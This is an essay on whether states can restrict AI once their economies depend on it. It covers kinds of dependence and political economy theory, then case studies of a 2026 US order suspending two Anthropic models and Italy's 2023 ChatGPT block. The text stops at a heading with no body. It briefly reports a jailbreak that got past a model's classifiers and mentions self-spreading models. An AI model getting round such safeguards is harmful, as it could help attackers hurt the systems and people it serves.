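# Can States Restrict AI Once Their Economies Depend on It?

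## What economic dependence on AI means and why it could block restriction

Governments restrict technologies for reasons of safety, national security and social protection, and artificial intelligence (AI) raises all of these concerns. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and campaigners have proposed limits on AI, from rules for particular uses to a worldwide halt on building more capable systems. Over the same period, companies and governments have adopted AI, and investors have staked very large sums on its growth. A restriction that would have cost little in 2020 could now be very expensive, which raises the question of whether states could still impose one and keep it in place.

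Three tests help in judging a restriction, because it can pass one and fail another. A state *enacts* a restriction when a body with legal authority adopts a binding rule; a speech, a voluntary pledge or a bill that never leaves committee does not count. The state *enforces* the restriction when it detects breaches and stops enough of them that the activity falls. Enforcement usually fails through leakage, when the restricted activity moves abroad or into hiding. The state *sustains* the restriction when it keeps the rule in force for as long as the rule's purpose requires, including after people have felt its downsides. Unlike a ban, a moratorium suspends an activity only for a set time or until some condition is met, so a moratorium that ends on schedule passes this last test.

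### What a government can restrict

Training builds an AI model, and inference runs the finished model to do work for users. Both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A government can therefore intervene at several points. It can order a company to withdraw a model already in service. It can forbid new training runs above a set amount of compute, which covers frontier models, the most capable at a given time. It can also limit the construction of data centres or control the chips, which are a choke point because whoever controls the few factories that make them controls the whole supply.

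Each kind of restriction affects different people. Withdrawing a model harms its users the same day. Halting new training takes nothing away from them, since a bank that answers its customers with an existing model can keep using it. It harms the developers, their investors, and the people a better model would have helped, most of whom will never know it. Limits on construction and chips fall somewhere between, because the same machines are used for training and inference.

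Training a model is also easier to police than running one. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Inspectors can find forbidden training by looking for very large buildings that use a lot of electricity, whereas to find a model being run illegally they may have to locate a few machines in an office.

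Halting training is a cheap option, but it works only while existing models are tolerable. If a finished model is dangerous, a halt comes too late, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

### Three kinds of dependence

**Investment dependence** is the reliance of share prices, lenders, construction and growth figures on continued AI spending. Estimates of how much this spending adds to growth vary widely. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, counts software, data centres, power plants and computing equipment, then adjusts for imports. By that method, AI supplied about 0.73 percentage points of the United States' 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, after imported computers and parts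 took off 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The consultancy Capital Economics estimates only about 0.3 points for 2025 and much the same for 2026, while the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo puts the contribution at 1.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Much of the variation comes from what each analyst counts and how each treats imports. For the third quarter, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that computer and software investment was about equal to AI-related imports, so the two roughly cancelled out in the accounts.

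A restriction on AI may do most of its economic damage by lowering share prices and so cutting shareholders' spending, rather than by reducing construction and equipment purchases. That damage could begin on the day the restriction is announced. Capital Economics estimates, in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off growth. It also estimates that richer Americans have spent more as their shares rose, adding roughly half a point to growth this year. A 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn that into a drag of half a point. This full-point swing would slow growth sharply but not cause a recession.

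How much of the stock market depends on AI is harder to measure. In 2025 the Bank of England's *All chips in!* reported that AI shares traded at 31 times expected earnings, compared with 19 times for the wider index. Even after the sell-off of autumn 2026, valuations depended heavily on technology companies delivering the profits investors expect from AI, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

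Lenders are exposed too. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) credits AI investment with supporting global growth but calls its financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because companies in the AI supply chain fund or guarantee one another, so trouble at one spreads to the rest. The Bank expects the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026) reports that this is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings.

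**Use dependence** is the reliance of firms, workers and public services on AI systems already in operation. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function. In the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, 24.6% had, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI more than small ones. The average over six successive surveys was 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026).

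A firm can use AI without depending on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Such a firm could lose its AI tools with little disruption. The survey dates from early 2026 and more capable models have come out since, so it probably understates how much firms depend on AI now. By contrast, 78% of small businesses that use AI said that limiting access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). That figure comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and reflects what owners fear,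 which may be more than they would lose, though the fear may matter more politically than the actual loss.

**State dependence** is the reliance of a government's own military, intelligence, cyber defence or tax revenue on AI. It is the hardest form of dependence to measure because the most important uses are secret. Barnett expects it to make states resist restrictions, perhaps by keeping the chips in their military data centres out of any inspection scheme or by stockpiling chips ahead of a ban. States can also depend on AI companies for information. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, points out that regulators mostly lack the computing resources and staff to test frontier models, so they rely on what developers report or choose to show them. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which is less than the major laboratories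 spend in a week. States that rely on developers in this way need their help to find out what to restrict.

### Why the costs of restriction carry so much political weight

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a hypothetical case, a limit on AI would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 200 million citizens. The public would gain $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But it would make sense for each company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop the limit, while no citizen would do even a day's work to defend $100, especially one who would get the money anyway if others did the work. Olson concluded that large groups stay unorganised unless somebody can compel their members to contribute or offer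 them something that only contributors receive.

Once an economy depends on the five companies, with pension savers holding their shares and small firms using their product, a restriction also hurts those savers and firms. By Olson's reasoning, this larger group is harder to organise, but the five companies can still organise it and now have a more persuasive case against the restriction.

Businesses can also influence governments without lobbying. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in any market economy because governments leave investment and hiring to private firms, and voters blame governments when investment and hiring fall. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), he added that governments are punished automatically for rules that hurt business. A company may cancel a project after a new rule simply because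 it expects less profit, without meaning to threaten anyone. Officials foresee this and drop the rule without being asked. Later writers call this the structural power of business. Britain may be an example. Chatham House observes that its government promised AI regulation but has instead concentrated on attracting American investment. However, Lindblom's theory is hard to test because this kind of power leaves little evidence, and fear of losing investment is hard to distinguish from a sincere wish for growth.

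Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, treats this power as variable. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, found that managers usually get their way while the public pays no attention, but lose much of that advantage when an issue becomes prominent. In a 2014 article, Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. HSBC could decline the British government's terms because it earned most of its money outside Britain. The strongest American banks could not refuse Washington's terms because they depended on the American market. If that carries over to AI, the United States has far more leverage over its own AI companies than their size would suggest, and a middle-sized country that hosts a few of their data centres has very little.

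In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other technologies and habits have developed around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised making choices that are easy to correct and keeping them that way, and did not conclude that control is hopeless. *Radical Optionality*, a recent proposal for AI policy, restates the dilemma and adds that the gap between breakthrough and wide use, once decades, has shrunk, and that advances now arrive within months.

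An AI moratorium may also fail because developers don't believe it will last. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later. In their example, a government says it will never build flood defences on a flood plain, so that nobody builds houses there. People build anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist. Similarly, developers who expect a government to abandon a moratorium because of its economic cost will go on leasing land and ordering chips. Every order raises that cost, which makes the government more likely to give in. A government can counter this by making the moratorium harder to reverse, for instance through a treaty or an agency that ministers cannot easily overrule. It can also impose the moratorium before the economy depends on AI.

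### The economic case for going slowly

None of this settles whether restriction is a good idea, a question that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model formally in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back.

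In the simplest case, a planner who cares about total output minus damage should move a sector to the new technology only when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the immediate gain, which is output with the new technology (Q_N) minus output with the old (Q_O). The right side is the expected loss. μ is the probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would strike, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The terms in brackets are the old output that a stuck sector permanently forgoes and the damage it continues to suffer, where δ is damage as a multiple of the sector's output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g turns a yearly flow into a present value.

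One illustration assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an expected wait of 20 years for the disaster if so, a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology, and damage of one to five times output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because damage grows with capability in this model, and because a short delay gives up little relative to the later gains when growth is fast.

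The 60 years should not be taken literally, because the example uses a 4% discount rate and the present value of a permanent loss rises sharply as growth approaches that rate. A loss that starts at one unit a year is worth about 71 units today in the slower-growth case and 500 in the faster one. The result also depends on assuming that people are risk-neutral and that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If some of the learning comes only from use, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge it may, early trials in a few sectors become worthwhile. When damages are small, faster growth speeds up adoption. The model has one economy and no foreign rival, and the new technology keeps improving even if nobody adopts it. The model therefore supports delaying use sector by sector, but it has little bearing on halting training.

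The term η, the chance of being stuck, matters most here because it expresses use dependence as a number. When η is zero, the right side is zero and society can adopt at once, because it can always go back. In the model, private firms adopt too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this by taxing use, at higher rates where reversal is less likely, or by barring the most hazardous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

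Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead finds that holding firms liable after harm occurs works better in many situations than restricting them beforehand. That would spare governments the guesswork. But it requires the state to impose heavy costs on an industry even after the economy depends on it, and the theories of Lindblom and of Kydland and Prescott give reason to doubt that the state would.

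### How the option to restrict could disappear

Barnett's paper covers the same loss of reversibility from the government's perspective. It assumes that states may one day want to stop frontier training with a compute limit that each can verify the others are following, and it lists fifteen developments that would make this harder. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
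|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips | States lose track of existing chips; states lose track of new production | |
| Limits on training compute | | Training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research | More efficient algorithms; new methods, including longer running of models |
| Dangerous models | | | Development of such a model; its release; release of a model that can spread by itself |
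| Political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; weak deterrence | Dependence of society and public support for AI; geopolitical change | |

Barnett thinks time is short because algorithms are quickly becoming more efficient. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years at the lowest rate, or about 28 in two years at the highest. By then, regulators who monitored only large data centres would miss such training runs.

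Dependence belongs to the political group. Barnett argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible costs of restraint rise, even if the risks of carrying on are larger. Those costs are immediate and fall on identifiable people and firms, whereas the benefit is a disaster that does not happen. In Barnett's scheme, dependence and company influence also reinforce each other, yet the paper rates company influence as reversible and dependence as difficult to reverse. That seems odd, because if the two really reinforce each other, a government would struggle to undo company influence while dependence lasted.

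These ratings are one researcher's judgements. No data support the claim about dependence, and surveys of business use suggest that in early 2026 most firms could still have managed without AI. The practical advice is still fairly easy to justify because the measures are cheap: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to tell training from inference, and requiring developers to report what their models can do. Barnett wants this done early, arguing that nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed.

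### Who would want a restriction

As AI spreads, it creates people with a grievance as well as dependence, and Barnett concedes that job losses and misuse could turn the public towards restraint. Olson's argument suggests that aggrieved people would matter when they can organise. People who live beside a planned data centre should organise well because they bear a concentrated harm, know who causes it and can meet in one room. An occupation that loses its work all at once might too.

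The harm to workers has so far been less likely to lead to political action. Soto and his colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board cite early evidence that AI affects young people more through slower hiring than through layoffs, and conclude that effects on the labour market remain confined to a few areas. People who were never hired have no former colleagues to organise with and may not know that AI was a factor. Most employees also don't seem to expect job losses. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. If the executives are right, many employees have a reason to support restriction that they don't yet know about.

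A shock could bring them together faster than gradual losses would. Chatham House thinks that lasting international rules on AI may come only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is plainly worse than acting. Culpepper's work on public attention suggests that business would have the least political influence at that point. But if the crisis comes late, use dependence will be at its highest, and the crisis may well involve a model that somebody has already trained. The government would then have the votes for a restriction, but only the economically costly kind would still be available.

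## The United States switches off two Anthropic models, June 2026

In June 2026 the United States imposed the costly kind of restriction, one on models that people were already using. On a Friday evening, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, from letting foreigners use its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic had cut off access to both for all its customers, including Americans. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

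### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 for general sale with much heavier safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days before, according to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

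Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with US officials on Friday, June 12. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 that afternoon, and a person close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

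Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had signed the letter. It required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could have access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter gave no reason and no end date. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that night that the company's older models stayed in service, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of those left.

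Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use that model again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

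### How export law reached a running model

The United States had no statute for recalling an AI model. The Commerce Department instead used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences before sensitive technology reaches foreign countries or foreign persons. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave two grounds. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

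A new export rule normally takes months because the Commerce Department publishes a draft and invites comments. The department can avoid this delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that no such review was needed, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say if Anthropic had applied for a licence.

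The order could reach people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco therefore fell under the order unless they had permanent residence.

It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A customer types a request and receives an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay on the company's servers. The bureau had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power.

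Rozenshtein (2026) describes a possible way round the problem in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That argument covers only dangerous answers, so to bar foreigners from asking Fable 5 about cooking or tax law, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones.

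A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The order was withdrawn on June 30, which left no order to challenge. The legal doubt made little practical difference over so short a time, because Anthropic complied with the order before disputing it. It would matter much more for a ban meant to last years, which would have to survive in court.

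### Two accounts of the danger

Rozenshtein relays the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only when the company refused. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but declined to say whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

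Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On the day of the order, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic names could do that too, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the openly published Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

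Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but its claim is specific and others can check it, whereas the government published no evidence. If the behaviour was dangerous enough to justify a recall, the same reasoning applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the department left that model alone. Officials may have had another reason that they did not give. One report, which Tech Policy Press says relied on a single source, suggested that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

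Some observers suspected that a grudge lay behind the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, treated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The administration said the order had nothing to do with those disputes. If hostility played a part, the case is weaker evidence that a government would act against an AI company it liked.

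### What the shutdown cost users

Tasks stopped halfway at companies that had built the models into their daily work, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Most of these companies had no claim under their contracts, because Anthropic was obeying the law. Their continuity plans did not help much either, because such plans deal with a supplier that fails, and Anthropic was still operating but could not legally provide the service.

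*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best measurement of the effect on work. Programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub propose each change as a pull request, which somebody then merges into the project or rejects. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped write the change. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

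While Fable 5 was available, 82% of the first group's pull requests named it. During the suspension under 1% did, so the order was almost perfectly effective among these users. About 75% instead named Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on a widely used coding test. Yet access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may be zero. The developers did not slow down either, each opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

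The switch-off may have harmed developers in ways that Hua could not see. Before Fable 5 existed, about 93% of the group's pull requests were already being merged within a week, so a better model could do little to raise that rate. In a sample of 2,019, 95% had been merged by the developers who wrote them, so a merge shows that the developer was satisfied but is weak evidence of quality. Only about 1% of merged pull requests written with Anthropic's tool had the model's name where Hua looked for it. If a developer spent longer on each change with Opus 4.8, the figures would not show a loss as long as the change was still merged.

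The bigger limitation is that Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Nobody could have retrained or dismissed staff because of it in that time, and anyone who had used Opus 4.8 on Monday could use it again on Saturday. Hua therefore measured the effect of losing an upgrade, which is weak evidence about use dependence.

It is harder to tell whether customers moved to rival companies. Of the 253 developers in Hua's group who were active during the suspension, only 84 opened a pull request that credited Claude, and the records do not show what the others used. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which is based on card payments, reports that Anthropic retook the lead in spending from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI was presumably ahead in June. But the data cover only Slash's own cards, and customers may have had other reasons to switch. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*,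 also based on payments data, reports that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June, so if many customers left in June, most of them soon returned.

### What it cost Anthropic

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualized sales rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. By late August, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors attributed this mainly to its high price and to older models being able to do most of the work. The government had switched off the company's most advanced product, but most of its income came from products the order did not affect.

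The order does not seem to have deterred investors for long. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Kahn noted on the first night that the order could put buyers off. By August, Hammond reported, investors expected the company to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion or more. They apparently treated the shutdown as a single event that was over, although the government had kept the power to repeat it.

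### Who pressed for reversal

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. The day before, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had published a letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. The signatories argued that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that defenders needed them to repair software before attackers exploited it, according to SC Media.

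This roughly fits Mancur Olson's theory. Anthropic claimed the model had hundreds of millions of users, but the people who organised within two days were specialists who knew one another and had a professional stake in it. They also argued about security, which was the government's own concern, and this probably made their case harder to dismiss than a complaint about lost sales.

The government also had to consider its own users. The Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). But officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

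Allied governments had received neither a warning nor an exemption. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, protested that the United States had no more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). At the G7 summit in France on June 17, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). He also looked for a way to give allies access through trusted partners (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). These appeals won no early exception. When Mythos 5 came back on June 26, it went to American organisations, and Europeans regained Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else.

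Several European politicians described the order as a kill switch. Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, objected that it was at worst a misjudged security measure and was not aimed at Europe. That is a fair point about motive, but losing a model does the same harm to a hospital or ministry whether or not the harm was intended.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. If AI follows the same course, each time the United States cuts off access, the next cutoff will have less effect, because foreign customers will move to suppliers it can't control. Macron promised more money for French AI companies that week. Few countries can get far in building their own frontier AI, however, since the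 United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used for frontier models.

### What Anthropic conceded, and the limits on GPT-5.6

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic when he lifted the controls. The company would look for security risks and address them without waiting for a complaint, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

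Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier wrongly stops more of customers' harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its compute. Anthropic acknowledged that this list included existing work, and it had already been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, so it conceded less than it appears to have.

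The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. At the government's request, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released its new GPT-5.6 models on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went along with this but said publicly that it was not the best process. In early July, according to Techzine's *Fable 5 promotion extended, GPT-5.6 on the way*, the company was about to make GPT-5.6 widely available, and it did so that month.

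Holding back GPT-5.6 was far less disruptive than recalling Fable 5, because no customer had yet built anything on it. OpenAI also did so at the government's request, without being ordered to. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but it gave officials no power to stop a release. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but the request came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic had shown what could happen to a company that refused, which must have made it harder to turn down. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models if they stayed outside the scheme.

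### Why the order lasted 18 days

Officials may have given way because the economy or the state needed the models. They may also have been satisfied with the repair, or with the wider bargain.

The timing is quite consistent with the US lifting the restrictions because the jailbreak had been fixed. In the first days of the dispute, a US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end it. Security experts expected a fix to take weeks, and the new classifier was ready in a little over two weeks. Lutnick's notice of withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that something had changed. But the fix explains less well why the notice also lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, since the classifier protected Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards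 by design.

The deal explains both. It covered Mythos, Fable and future models, and Anthropic kept consulting the government about which other partners could have Mythos 5. It also gave officials a developer's commitment backed by the threat of another letter, which the June 2 order had not given them. On this reading, the government settled once it had gained more than it could have by keeping the models off. The repair was probably a condition of the deal, and it helps explain why the deal took until the end of June.

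Dependence seems to have played a smaller part. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to end the ban quickly because a long one could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That would be an example of investment dependence, and it is plausible, but none of the officials who explained the withdrawal gave it as a reason. State dependence has somewhat better support, since organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back four days before the order ended. Use dependence explains very little, because the models had been on sale for only three days and a near substitute was available throughout.

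The episode shows that a government can stop a model within hours, against the wishes of a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, if that company runs the model on servers it controls and has to obey that government. It does not show how long the government could keep such an order in place if people had no substitute. An order that also covered Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's models would have taken away the tools that most of Hua's developers turned to. Some would then have tried Kimi K2.7, which a letter to its maker would not have switched off, because anyone with enough chips can run their own copy.

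## Two bans whose evasion was measured: ChatGPT in Italy and Bitcoin mining in China

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide, so its customers could not regain access by pretending to be in another country. Most restrictions cover only one country and can be evaded this way. Researchers measured how people responded to two older bans of this kind. In 2023 Italy cut its residents off from ChatGPT, a finished AI model. In 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, which, like training a model, takes large amounts of computing power and electricity.

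### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the president of Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately and was to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days earlier, a data breach had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details.

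The Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or forbid the processing of personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, adds that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check ages, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13. The Garante's president had acted alone under an emergency rule, and the full authority ratified the order on April 8.

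The order concerned data, but ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. On April 11 the Garante gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet requirements on what it told people about their data, what rights it gave them (including people who had never used ChatGPT), and its legal basis for using the data. OpenAI's response satisfied the Garante, and ChatGPT was back by April 28.

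The Garante wanted OpenAI to change its practices, so it did not matter much if some Italians kept using ChatGPT in the meantime. Evasion would matter far more to a government trying to keep people away from a dangerous model.

### What the block did to programmers' work

Kreitmeir and Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used the block as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They measured how each group changed from the week before the block to the week after, then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally.

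Kreitmeir and Raschky preferred to measure output by releases, which are finished versions of programs that developers publish for others to download. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days after the ban. The average chance was 2.4%, so they reported that output had fallen by about half. They found no effect over the next three working days.

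That headline result is weaker than it sounds. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and developers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. The group with the large drop included about 960 Italians, so the effect is roughly two dozen fewer releases.

A year later the same economists replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and covered four working days on either side of the block. Overall output did not change significantly. Developers with newer accounts, opened in 2017 or later, did slightly more. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed.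 Developers with older accounts produced about as much as before but resolved fewer issues, which are reported bugs and other tasks. Apart from the rise in accepted changes, these differences are only marginally significant.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 often wrote code with faults that beginners could not spot, so losing it saved them time. This is plausible, but it would tell us little about losing a 2026 model. The two studies also differ on who was affected. In the 2023 study, the fall in releases was clearest among people with older accounts. In the 2024 study, those people were largely unaffected, and releases no longer appear as a separate measure. The safest reading is that any effect was small and brief. As with Fable 5, programmers still had a substitute. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy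 throughout the ban.

### How Italians looked for a way round

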